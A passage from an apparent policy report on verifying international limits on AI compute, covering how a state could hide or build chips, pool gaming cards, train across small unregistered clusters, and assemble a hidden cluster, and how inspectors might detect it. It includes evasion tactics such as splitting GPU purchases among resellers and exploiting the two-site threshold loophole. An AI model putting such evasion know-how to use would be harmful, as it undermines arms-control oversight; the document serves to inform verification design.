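Installing more machines would hardly help in that time. Going from buying HBM tools to mass production with decent yields usually takes one to two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* (2024). The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that a new fab takes at least three to four years from the decision to build to the start of production. Real projects can take even longer. XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan, began building an HBM line for 3,000 wafers a month in February 2024, and nobody has confirmed that the line has produced anything.

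The danger is much greater if the party does most of the expansion while still complying. CXMT is building a new fab in Shanghai, with machines going in during the second half of 2026 and volume production due in 2027. It is also building a plant there to stack and package HBM. Both could be legal under an agreement that limited only the number of finished chips. Once they were ready, the government could leave the agreement and start production within months.

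An agreement would therefore have to limit factory capacity as well as chips, and it would have to cover chipmaking tools in storage. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected American sanctions. Stored tools are also a kind of reserve, though they take a year or more to become useful.

Satellite images, equipment orders and hiring would reveal a large expansion of chip production long before the first wafer was made. Switching an existing line from phone chips to AI chips would be faster and far less visible from outside.

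### Building a secret fab

A secret fab would need hundreds of specialized machines. The most conspicuous are the lithography machines, which print the circuits, and most of the good ones come from one Dutch company, ASML. Its older NXT:1980 model can make the generation of chips that Huawei uses, and Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that ASML could still sell it to China. The fab would also need a steady supply of very pure chemicals, and SMIC and CXMT still buy significant amounts of these from foreign sole suppliers.

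The fab wouldn't have to be enormous. By the same arithmetic as for diversion, 2,000 wafers a month would give 20,000 H100e if yields matched those at an established fab, though they probably wouldn't at first. The builders would need three or four years, and then a secret source of HBM larger than all of CXMT's expected output for 2026. They could use slower memory instead, but the chips would be worse.

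Huawei has built a network of fabs through shell companies, presumably to get around sanctions, but SemiAnalysis still worked out that its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. A fab for 2,000 wafers a month would cost much less and be easier to miss, but its owner would still have to explain where the machines went.

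A government can hide what a fab makes more easily than it can hide the fab itself. Reporters know that XMC has a memory line but not whether it works, and that Huawei has an HBM supplier but not who it is. A government could declare that a fab makes car chips and use it to make AI dies at night. Inspectors could expose this with a single unannounced visit if the agreement gave them access to fabs with no declared connection to AI.

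Equipment records will also become less useful if China makes more of its own machines. In July 2026 Semafor mentioned reports that a state-backed Chinese company would mass-produce lithography machines. Epoch AI doubts that China will have the most advanced kind before 2030, but a covert project could manage with older ones. Foreign sales records would not cover a fab equipped entirely by Chinese suppliers, so inspectors would have to monitor the toolmakers as well.

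## Consumer graphics cards and small unregistered clusters

A party that can't hide enough AI chips or make extra ones could turn to hardware that nobody counts. Video game players own millions of graphics cards, which are closely related to the chips a ceiling would cover. A party could also divide ordinary AI chips among clusters too small to need registering. In both cases, it would have to train one model across many separate sites. In 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* called this technically infeasible on a massive scale, but developers have since trained fairly large models this way.

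### What a gaming card can do

Nvidia's AI chips descend from its gaming hardware. Engineers designed graphics processors (GPUs) for games and 3D images, which involve the same kind of parallel calculation as AI. Nvidia later added circuits specifically for AI, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) recounts. Its gaming cards now have such circuits too. The table compares the RTX 5090, a top gaming card released in 2025, with the H100, using Nvidia's rated figures for the hardware:

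| | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 210 | 990 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Speed of reading memory | 1.8 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Fastest link to other chips | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Price at release | $2,000 | $34,000 |

By speed, the gaming card counts as 0.21 H100e and costs about $9,400 per H100e, so it is a much cheaper way to buy raw computing power. Developers pay more for H100s largely because they have more memory and faster links between chips. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so it has to be split across several that constantly pass results to each other, and gaming cards do this about seven times more slowly. Older cards are worse, such as the RTX 3080 Ti, which has only 12 GB of memory and cost $1,199 at release, according to *Consumer-Oriented Computing* (2025).

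The total computing power of these cards is uncertain. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) leaves a precise estimate of how much someone could pool from consumer cards to future work. As a rough guess, suppose that 100 million fairly recent cards are in use and that the average one is a quarter as fast as an RTX 5090. Together they would amount to about 5 million H100e, a quarter of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. With half as many cards at half that speed, the total would be 1.3 million H100e.

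Most of these cards are out of a cheater's reach because they are in private homes. The best precedent for pooling them is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak it had about 280,000 GPUs, less than 0.3% of the number assumed above. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a network with Folding@home's peak speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twenty times the limit in the MIRI draft agreement. But Folding@home's calculations were very different from AI training, and Kryś and colleagues warn against converting its speed directly.

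A government would more likely buy new cards in bulk. Reaching 100,000 H100e would take about 470,000 RTX 5090s, which would cost roughly $950 million at the release price. A single order of that size would be hard to hide from Nvidia, but the government could split it among thousands of shops and resellers who have no reason to ask what the cards are for.

### Whether a ceiling would cover gaming cards

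A ceiling on only the chips sold for AI would miss gaming cards, but one on all advanced chips would cover far too much. Data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

The MIRI draft avoids having to draw this line. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no sharp boundary separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so their definition can include hardware repurposed for AI. The draft instead limits how much computing power can be in one place without being reported. They set the limit at 16 H100e, which ordinary people would almost never exceed by accident, so it wouldn't affect gamers. But it would also let anyone keep 75 RTX 5090s in a room without reporting them.

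At 40% utilization, 75 cards would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, or longer if the slow links between them reduced the speed. A single room of cards is therefore not much of a threat, but many rooms used by one party might be.

### How distributed training works

In ordinary training, each chip works through a share of the data, calculates a small improvement to the model's weights and exchanges it with the other chips before continuing. Chips do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Home internet connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI calculates that, at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take eight days for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. A full training run requires about 235,000 exchanges and would therefore take 5,000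 years.

The solution is to exchange updates much less often. In a method called DiLoCo, which Google researchers and others have since refined, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data. After as many as 500 steps, the sites average their changes and start again from the result. This cuts the traffic up to 500-fold. In one run on GPUs on several continents, INTELLECT-1, the sites worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time and then took about seven minutes to synchronize. Developers can also compress the updates. A later project, Covenant-72B, shrank them by a factor of 146 with almost no loss of quality.

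Training this way wastes computation because the copies diverge between exchanges, and the average of many separately trained copies is worse than one model trained on all the data together. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data center to train an equally good model.

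Memory is also a constraint if every site has to hold a complete copy of the model. Sites can instead split one copy between them, which lets gaming cards with little memory take part. Pluralis Research, a startup, used a volunteer network to train a model with 7.5 billion weights this way. However, splitting the model requires sites to exchange results in the middle of each calculation, so a slow connection delays training more.

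### The largest public runs

As of May 2026, the largest published run based on DiLoCo was Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The model has about 72 billion weights and matches Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. The run used about a thousandth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the breakout calculations above. It used about half of what the MIRI draft would allow, although the draft would have required approval and monitoring for it.

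Epoch AI finds that the largest distributed runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the largest runs of any kind. If both trends held, distributed runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the trends will hold. Judging from Folding@home and the money invested in Bitcoin mining, it estimates that the distributed networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, and it doesn't expect distributed runs to catch up this decade.

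These projects depend on volunteers and startups, so their size is weak evidence of what a government could do. Kryś and colleagues distinguish between decentralised training, where many parties contribute hardware and nobody is in charge, and distributed training, where one organization controls all the sites. A covert state project would be distributed. It could buy identical hardware and wouldn't risk volunteers switching off their machines.

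Existing networks are already large enough to matter under a strict limit. Templar, the largest that Epoch AI found at the end of 2025, performed about 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second. At that speed it would pass 10^24 FLOP in 13 days but take nearly 18 years to reach 5 × 10^26.

### MIRI's simulation

In April 2026 MIRI published a summary of a study of how far a party could get with clusters that each stayed below the draft's limit of 16 H100e. The full report by Robi Rahman, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, followed in May. Rahman built a simulator that takes the efficiency losses measured in published experiments and extrapolates them to larger networks. He assumed ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second and training runs of up to 740 days. These are the cheapest ways he found to reach several amounts of training:

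| Training compute reached (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Efficient single-site run of equal quality (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (the MIRI draft's limit) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The compute figures in the first column already allow for the losses from training at separate sites. The last column also allows for the small size of the models. Because each site has little memory, the project has to train a fairly small model on far more data than is efficient.

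The results suggest that a limit of 10^24 FLOP would be hard to enforce, since two small clusters could break it in two years. They are more reassuring about the most advanced models. Going from 34 sites to 4,706 costs over 120 times as much, but the size of the efficient run needed to produce an equally good model only about triples. Even the biggest network in the table would produce a model equivalent to one from an efficient run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 4% of the 5 × 10^26 target.

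Rahman nevertheless concludes that distributed training could produce models that match current frontier models. That seems too strong given his own figures. He considers the quality adjustment too harsh for models trained on moderately more data than is efficient, because developers often do this on purpose to make a model cheaper to run. But the model trained on his largest network would use 51 times the efficient amount of data for its size.

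The figures for large networks are also uncertain. The experiments behind the main efficiency estimates used at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion weights, while the simulator extrapolates to up to 250 times more copies. It also assumes that the project never runs out of fresh training data and that all sites finish each round at the same time. But techniques keep improving. The simulator originally assumed that developers could compress updates 16-fold, and Rahman had to raise this to 150-fold after Covenant-72B.

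### The memory limit

Before this study, every reporting threshold for clusters that governments had adopted or researchers had proposed measured only computing power. Such thresholds favor older chips with a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty A100s count as just under 16 H100e but have 4,000 GB of memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s. They can therefore train a larger model at each site and waste less computation.

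MIRI responded by amending its draft. A cluster must now be registered if it exceeds either 16 H100e or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI's April summary claims that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. The full report repeats the fivefold increase but estimates that the cost rises by only about 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Applying the full report's figures to the table would give roughly 170 sites and $46 million instead of 34 sites and $31 million.

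The amendment does nothing about the two-site violation. Sixteen H100s have exactly 1,280 GB of memory, so two such clusters would comply with both limits and could still exceed 10^24 FLOP together. The draft forbids separate clusters from working together on one job, but inspectors would have to discover the violation.

The amended text limits "accelerator memory" without specifying which kind, so it is unclear whether the limit covers gaming cards, which use GDDR, a cheaper memory than the HBM in AI chips. Rahman's report describes the limit as one on HBM and expects it to exempt rendering farms, the clusters that studios use to produce computer graphics. If GDDR counts, 40 RTX 5090s reach the limit, and a small animation studio might have to register. If it doesn't, a party can keep 75 cards with a total of 2,400 GB in one room. The cards' slow links make this memory less useful than the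 same amount in H100s, but the simulations cover only data-center chips, so they don't measure the difference. Negotiators should settle the wording before signing, because an exemption for GDDR would give cheaters a reason to switch to gaming cards.

### Could inspectors find the sites?

Internet traffic is unlikely to expose a distributed project. Rahman estimates that a site could contribute to a run of 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 megabits per second, while the average American connection uploads at 57 megabits per second. The traffic would be encrypted, and the project could vary its timing to disguise it. Slowing everyone's connection to 10 megabits per second would raise the cost of such a run from $31 million to $2.8 billion, but no government is likely to do that.

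MIRI instead argues, in its April summary, that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, that technicians would have to visit each one to install and repair the machines, and that some of those technicians would reveal it. The party would also have to acquire the chips after officials had begun tracking nearly all of them.

This argument is convincing for a very large network but much weaker for a small one. The biggest network in the full report's main table has 4,706 sites, not tens of thousands, and a party could reach 10^25 FLOP with 34 sites, or perhaps 170 under the memory limit. A few trusted employees could look after two sites. Rahman's ratings are also more cautious than the summary. He rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against companies and other private groups but gives them a low rating against states. He rates chip registries, the memory limit and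 short-notice inspections as moderately effective against states.

Inspecting one site might turn up evidence of the others. But some newer training methods keep working when sites drop out, so shutting down one site might not stop the run. Rahman recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation.

Other researchers doubt that verification should cover clusters this small. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider only projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. They count such chips as one cluster even if the owner spreads them over many places. Inspectors would therefore look for a network of 4,706 small sites, but not for a network of two, and probably not for one of 34, which would have only about 540 chips. Baker and colleagues exclude smaller projects because checking them would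 require more precise methods and might intrude on consumer hardware.

The two sides disagree mostly because they want to prevent different things. MIRI wants to stop training at a scale that many developers have already exceeded, so it has to worry about a few dozen chips. Baker and colleagues want to oversee the most powerful models, for which small networks matter little today. They expect this to change as chips and algorithms improve, and think preventing any fixed capability forever is probably unrealistic. In their view, verification gives governments time to prepare defenses before dangerous capabilities spread.

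Scher and colleagues also warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving at the present rate of threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that requires 75 gaming cards today would require only one after about four years. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarizes the most sceptical position, which comes from a critic named Mueller. He argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control over the world's computers. His argument goes too far for now, since Covenant-72B was much smaller than the leading runs. Kryś and colleagues point out that distributed training changes how developers can arrange their chips but doesn't reduce the number they need. *Hardware-Level Governance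 of AI Compute* still treats the argument as serious, and warns that within a decade authorities could lose the ability to detect the largest runs by physical means.

A government that had already decided to cheat would also have little reason to stay below 16 H100e per site, except to make each site look legal if inspectors found it. Hiding 100,000 H100e at such small sites would take 6,250 of them. Using 100 buildings with 1,000 H100e each would lose much less efficiency and require far fewer people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that advances in distributed training may make it hard to exempt even data centers with hundreds or a few thousand chips from monitoring. Sites of that size seem more dangerous than gaming cards because they would be large enough to train efficiently but small enough to fit in ordinary commercial buildings.

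## How long concealed chips take to become a working cluster

Concealed chips can't train anything until their owner installs them in a building, supplies power and cooling, and connects them to each other. This takes about two to five months if a finished site is ready, and up to about two years if the owner starts with empty land. The comparisons here use a reserve of 100,000 H100e, which was the size of the world's largest cluster in September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

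### From crates to a training run

Construction crews can prepare the building and the power supply at the same time. Cooling equipment goes in as the building nears completion. AI servers need a lot of it because they tend to use more than ten times the industry average power for the same space (Cottier and Bye 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*), so many use liquid cooling. In the servers described in Supermicro's *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster*, pipes in each rack bring in cool liquid and carry the warmed liquid away.

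Technicians then install the racks and the network. If the network is poor, chips sit idle until they receive results from other chips. NVIDIA (2024) claims that its networking equipment kept a 100,000-chip cluster at 95% of full data speed, and that standard Ethernet would reach only 60%. The company sells this equipment, so the comparison may favor its own products, but a reserve still has to include switches, network cards and cables as well as chips. A party that had stored bare chips would also need a few more weeks to build servers.

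The last step is software and fault-finding. Engineers run small jobs, remove machines that crash or run slowly, and work up to the whole cluster. Roughly, then:

assembly time = longer of (building + cooling) and (power) + racks and network + fault-finding

The formula somewhat overstates the time, because technicians can fill the first hall while builders finish the next, and engineers can test early racks while later ones arrive.

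### Colossus, the fastest known case

Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. Musk wrote that his team had brought 100,000 H100s online in 122 days "from start to finish", as Fortune (2024) reported. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a history of the site based on satellite images, filings and company statements, dates the first visible work to April 24, the first 25,000 chips to August 11 and the full 100,000 to September 2, a total of 131 days. The September date probably relies on Musk's own announcement.

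Nvidia says xAI began training 19 days after the first rack arrived. If training began around August 11, the racks started arriving in late July, and xAI installed all 100,000 chips in about six weeks. It spent the preceding three months on the building, power and cooling.

xAI built the first Colossus in an empty Electrolux factory, although Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, describe it as built "from scratch". The factory already had a large gas main, a water main with spare capacity and a substation, according to *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024), a presentation by the Memphis utility MLGW. The 122 days also exclude the time spent finding a site and buying the chips. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter article, says that Phoenix LLC bought the building in December 2023 and that xAI had been building for six months by June. Epoch AI's history records no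 work before late April, so xAI may have spent the earlier months planning.

Electricity was the hardest part. The substation could supply 8 MW immediately, and the utility planned to raise this to 50 MW by August 1. The upgrade cost $760,000, according to WREG, a local television station. Epoch AI estimates that the first 25,000 chips and their servers needed 35 MW, which the upgraded substation could have supplied. The full 100,000 needed 139 MW before cooling. xAI got the rest from mobile gas generators, which began arriving in June, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. Aerial photographs later showed 35 gas turbines at the site. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025, four months after Musk's announcement, xAI was still running temporary generators while it waited for a substation that would deliver its first 150 MW from the grid.

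Without the generators, xAI would have waited far longer for power. Cleanview says that utilities had told xAI the wait would be years, and that new data centers in Virginia and the surrounding grid region wait five years or more. A government could put a secret site ahead of other customers, but the site would still need transformers and power lines.

Companies may also count a chip as installed well before it does useful work. xAI says it doubled Colossus to about 200,000 chips in 92 more days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. Epoch AI dates the doubling to February 17, 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000.

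### Colossus 2 and Horinger

xAI's next site in Memphis was larger and took longer. It also started with an existing building, which dates from 2023. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the start of land clearing at February 28, 2025. By September 8, crews had installed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, but the gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi were not fully connected. The turbines looked ready on October 19, and Epoch AI believes the first cluster came online around then. That makes 233 days for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, or 278,000 H100e.

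Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* gives a shorter figure of six months to reach 200 MW, but that seems to describe the cooling rather than a running cluster. It also reports, citing SemiAnalysis, that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months for similar clusters. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the gigawatt-scale sites that Epoch AI tracks, though these are far bigger than a reserve of 100,000 H100e would need.

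Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how long building on empty land can take in China. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, crews began clearing the land on October 8, 2023. The first building for AI chips was structurally complete by February 24, 2025, at most 505 days later, and a satellite image from June 11 suggests it was operating. That building held only about 19,000 H100e. The site reached an estimated 81,000 H100e in August 2026, 34 months after work began. Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 for that estimate.

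Those 34 months probably overstate how long a determined government would need. Huawei put up the buildings in stages and was short of chips throughout, whereas a government with a warehouse full of chips could construct several buildings at once. But a finished building may not start operating quickly. Another building at Horinger was nearly complete in February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but Epoch AI didn't consider it operational until May 2026. Satellite images can't show whether Huawei was waiting for cooling, chips or customers. *Where Are All The Data Centers*, an article by an industry critic in Where's Your Ed At, cites unnamed sources who say that a third building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was complete but had barely any equipment in it nearly two years into the project.

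Huawei's chips also need more power than Nvidia's for the same computing. Horinger's 81,000 H100e use about 170 MW, so 100,000 would use 210 MW. The ratio of power to computing at another Chinese site, described in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, implies about 180 MW for 100,000 H100e. The first Colossus needed 139 MW for 100,000 H100s, and the newer Nvidia chips in Colossus 2 would need 86 MW for the same computing power. A reserve of Ascend chips would therefore need a site with more than twice the power and cooling of one built for an equally powerful reserve of the newest smuggled Nvidia chips.

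### Getting a large cluster to run reliably

A big training run breaks down often because one failure can stop all of its thousands of chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, or about one every three hours. Meta traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. It still spent over 90% of the time on useful training, because its software found most faults and restarted the job automatically.

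At the same failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have an interruption about every 30 minutes. Each interruption wastes the time needed to restart plus the time spent on work since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. If each one wasted 15 minutes in total, Meta's cluster would have lost about 8% of its time, but the larger one would lose half. A training run that should take 146 days would then take 292. A team with 100,000 chips therefore has to recover from faults much faster than Meta did, or design the run so that most of the cluster keeps working when one machine fails.

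Power can also cause faults, because demand swings sharply when thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. At Colossus, xAI used Tesla batteries to buffer these swings, according to R&D World.

Teams using Chinese chips would probably need longer. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for these chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. The chips are improving, though. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips* reports that a group including Huawei says it completed post-training, the later stage that adjusts an already trained model, for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. A thousand of these chips are equivalent to about 760 H100e. Training a model from scratch on more than 100 times as many chips would be much harder.

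The published build histories record when chips came online, but not when a long run first became stable. It is reasonable to assume that fault-finding takes 30 days for an experienced team with familiar chips and 60 days for a less experienced one. It could easily take longer with Ascend chips.

### Timelines for 100,000 H100e

These are the durations for each step:

| Step | Duration | Evidence | Can overlap with |
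|---|---|---|---|
| Building on empty land | Up to 505 days | Measured at Horinger | Power |
| Power from mobile generators | 3 to 4 months | Reported for Colossus | Building and cooling |
| Cooling | Up to 192 days | Measured at Colossus 2, for 200 MW | Power and the end of construction |
| Racks and network | 41 to 90 days | Lower figure inferred from Colossus, upper figure assumed | Cooling and power, hall by hall |
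| Fault-finding | 30 to 60 days | Assumed | Installation of later racks |

The 90 days for racks is the time Epoch AI allows for fitting out a finished building at Horinger with servers. For American sites, Epoch AI assumes a default of 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, including interior work, racks and network. It extends this if images show that power or cooling is missing.

How long the whole job takes depends mostly on what the party has built beforehand:

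| Starting point | Until the chips are on | With fault-finding |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prepared site | 41 to 90 days | 71 to 150 days |
| Existing building to convert | 131 to 323 days | 161 to 383 days |
| Chips in storage and no site | 456 to 595 days | 486 to 655 days |

At a prepared site, the building, power and cooling are ready, so the party needs time only to install racks and find faults. Most of the assembly time has passed before it decides to cheat.

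For a conversion, the low figure is the measured time at Colossus. The high figure adds 90 days to the 233 days at Colossus 2, assuming that the racks can't go in until the power is ready. Power will probably determine how long a conversion takes. Both cases are imperfect models for an ordinary data center, which would already have a power connection and some cooling. A data center with enough power for 100,000 H100e might be ready faster than Colossus was. But one with 10 MW for its servers could run only about 7,000 H100s, so the party would need a very large data center or many small ones.

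Using many small sites could save time. A group of 1,000 H100s needs about 1.4 MW, and Where's Your Ed At describes a 1 MW data center in Raleigh, North Carolina, that occupies 4,000 square feet. Crews could convert 100 such buildings in parallel without waiting for a large power connection, though this would require more staff and make training less efficient.

If the party has no site, the total depends mainly on how long it takes to build one. Estimates range from 15 months, SemiAnalysis's figure for large American clusters, to about 20 months, which adds 90 days of rack installation to Horinger's 505 days of construction. Both assume that power is ready in time, and a party that depended on a slow grid connection could wait years longer.

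All these times come from companies that worked in the open. A covert project would have to hide its construction and power use, and perhaps avoid some suppliers, which would slow it down. But it would already have its chips, and a government could ignore planning rules and lawsuits. The 180 days of assembly in the earlier breakout example would fit a fast conversion but be very optimistic for a party with no site.

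### What waiting costs

A party could store its chips for years and assemble them only when it wanted to break out, but newer chips would overtake them in the meantime. Computing power per chip has grown 1.6-fold a year in the leading AI supercomputers, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and about 1.4-fold a year among AI chips in general. At those rates, a chip stored for three years would be between a quarter and two-fifths as fast as a new one. Huawei plans even faster gains. Its Ascend 980, due in 2029, should be about seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as the 950DT of late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. By then, 100,000 stored 950DTs would match about 14,000 980s.

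Old chips also use more electricity for the same work. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that computing power per watt improves by a third each year, so after three years the stored chips would need about 2.4 times as much electricity as new ones.

Having stored chips overtaken by newer ones matters most to a party trying to keep up with others, since the stored chips would take no longer than before to complete a run of a fixed size. If the agreement also froze chip production, no newer chips would overtake the stored ones, and the party would lose much less by waiting.

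Meta's data don't support the argument that a covert project would run out of working chips because most GPUs break after about five years of use. Over 54 days, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and faulty GPU memory caused 72. If each interruption meant a dead chip, about 9% of the chips would fail per year. Many probably didn't, so the true rate may be lower. If 9% of the remaining chips failed every year, 62% would still be working after five years. More than half would fail in that time only if the annual rate were above 13%. But 54 days of data on fairly new chips can't show whether failures rise with age.

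Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit supercomputer, which had 27,648 Nvidia V100s, ran from 2018 until November 2024. The laboratory could replace failed parts, so this shows that a large GPU cluster can last six years, but not that most of its original chips did. Five years is probably closer to when companies find it worthwhile to replace working chips than to when most chips break.

Chips in storage should last longer still, since they avoid the heat and electrical stress of constant use. There seems to be little published evidence on how well complete AI servers survive years in a warehouse, and their pumps, seals and batteries may age worse than the chips.

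Once the cluster is running, the party would need spares. At a failure rate of 9% a year, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would lose about 3,600 chips during a 146-day run and nearly 18,000 over 740 days. A party with a large reserve could replace these with chips from its reserve servers, but it might run out of cheaper parts, such as power supplies, cables or network cards, and be unable to order more without attracting attention.

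Lack of practice may be the larger problem. Meta trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, on 992 A100s in about 124 servers. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and engineers had to take more than 100 servers out of service at some point. Two years later, Llama 3 used about 16 times as many chips and needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days. xAI also had some experience before Colossus, having trained Grok 2 on 8,000 GPUs, according to R&D World. Technicians for a covert project could learn to handle racks, cooling and repairs at declared data centers. But if the agreement banned large training runs, after a few years hardly anyone would have recent experience of keeping one going.

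## Power, cooling and logistics as signs of hidden chips

A working cluster uses a lot of electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it needs power lines and cooling equipment that outsiders may notice. Inspectors can look for a running cluster with satellites and electricity records. Stored chips don't need power or cooling, so inspectors have to look for them mostly in shipping and purchase records.

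### The power and size of 100,000 H100e

An H100 by itself draws 700 watts, according to Scher and colleagues. Servers, network equipment and cooling roughly double that. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that xAI's Colossus has 200,000 chips and that xAI asked the local utility for 300 MW:

300 MW ÷ 200,000 chips = 1.5 kW per chip

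1.5 kW × 100,000 chips = 150 MW

The 300 MW is a requested supply, not a measured draw, and 150 MW may be a little low. Epoch AI normally calculates a site's total peak power by adding 20% to 40% to the power for computing. That would raise its figure for the first 100,000 chips from 139 MW to between 167 and 195 MW.

One building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs about 147 MW of power by Epoch AI's best estimate. That is enough to supply more than 100,000 American homes, and twice the average capacity of the 137 American cryptocurrency mines mentioned in *How to Catch a GPU*.

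The figure also depends on the kind of chip. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100e on 237 MW, before cooling, and projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in late 2028. The power needed for 100,000 H100e would thus fall from 119 MW to 44 MW in about two years, whereas the same capacity in Ascend chips would need about 210 MW. Inspectors looking for 100,000 H100e would have to know which chips were missing to know what size of power connection to expect.

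A stored reserve takes up little space. A server usually holds eight H100s and weighs about 130 kg, so a reserve of 100,000 chips would come in 12,500 servers weighing about 1,600 tonnes. If each packed server takes up 0.75 cubic meters, the reserve would fit in about 150 forty-foot shipping containers, or in a warehouse the size of a football field. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that 100 H100e can run inside one 12-meter container with their cooling, so the reserve would need at most 1,000 containers even in working order, and a large container ship carries over 10,000.

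### Electricity

Data centers run day and night at nearly constant power, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Utility records can show this pattern. *How to Catch a GPU* works out how distinctive it would be for clusters of different sizes, using a round figure of 1 kW per H100e:

| Cluster (H100e) | Constant draw | Typical cooling | Innocent sites that look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
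| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, large hospital campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses |

Even a constant 10 MW load doesn't show that a site has AI chips. A 2023 study estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, and it probably missed many corporate and Chinese ones. Inspectors would have to rule out all of these, as well as mines and factories.

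They would also need records for individual customers or substations, because a single cluster would not be noticeable in national totals. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites as a precedent economists who compared China's energy use with its reported growth and suspected that the growth figures were exaggerated. But a 150 MW cluster would use only about 1.3 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 0.01% of the electricity China generates.

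Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating the computation performed at a known site from the energy supplied to it. With hardware like that at Colossus and 40% utilization, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 526 gigawatt-hours, regardless of the number of chips. A run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 1 gigawatt-hour, about as much as 100 American homes use in a year. Electricity records could therefore help enforce a limit near the size of today's largest runs, but would be almost useless for enforcing one as low as MIRI's.

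The main weakness of utility records is that the suspected country's government could alter them. The physical grid connection is harder to disguise. Supplying 150 MW normally requires high-voltage lines and a substation. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants. They think it unlikely that buried transmission lines supply any large data center today.

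Analysts can sometimes estimate a substation's capacity from its size. At Colossus, one substation looked about as large as another that the local utility had labeled 150 MW, and the utility later announced another 150 MW for the site. This is harder in China and the Gulf, where substations are often inside buildings.

A site that generates its own power won't appear in grid records, but its generators may be visible. Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data center showed 35 gas turbines, but the company had permits for only 15. The photographs revealed the extra turbines because the site's location was already known. Many ordinary factories and data centers also generate their own power, so turbines alone would not make an unknown site suspicious.

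### Cooling and water

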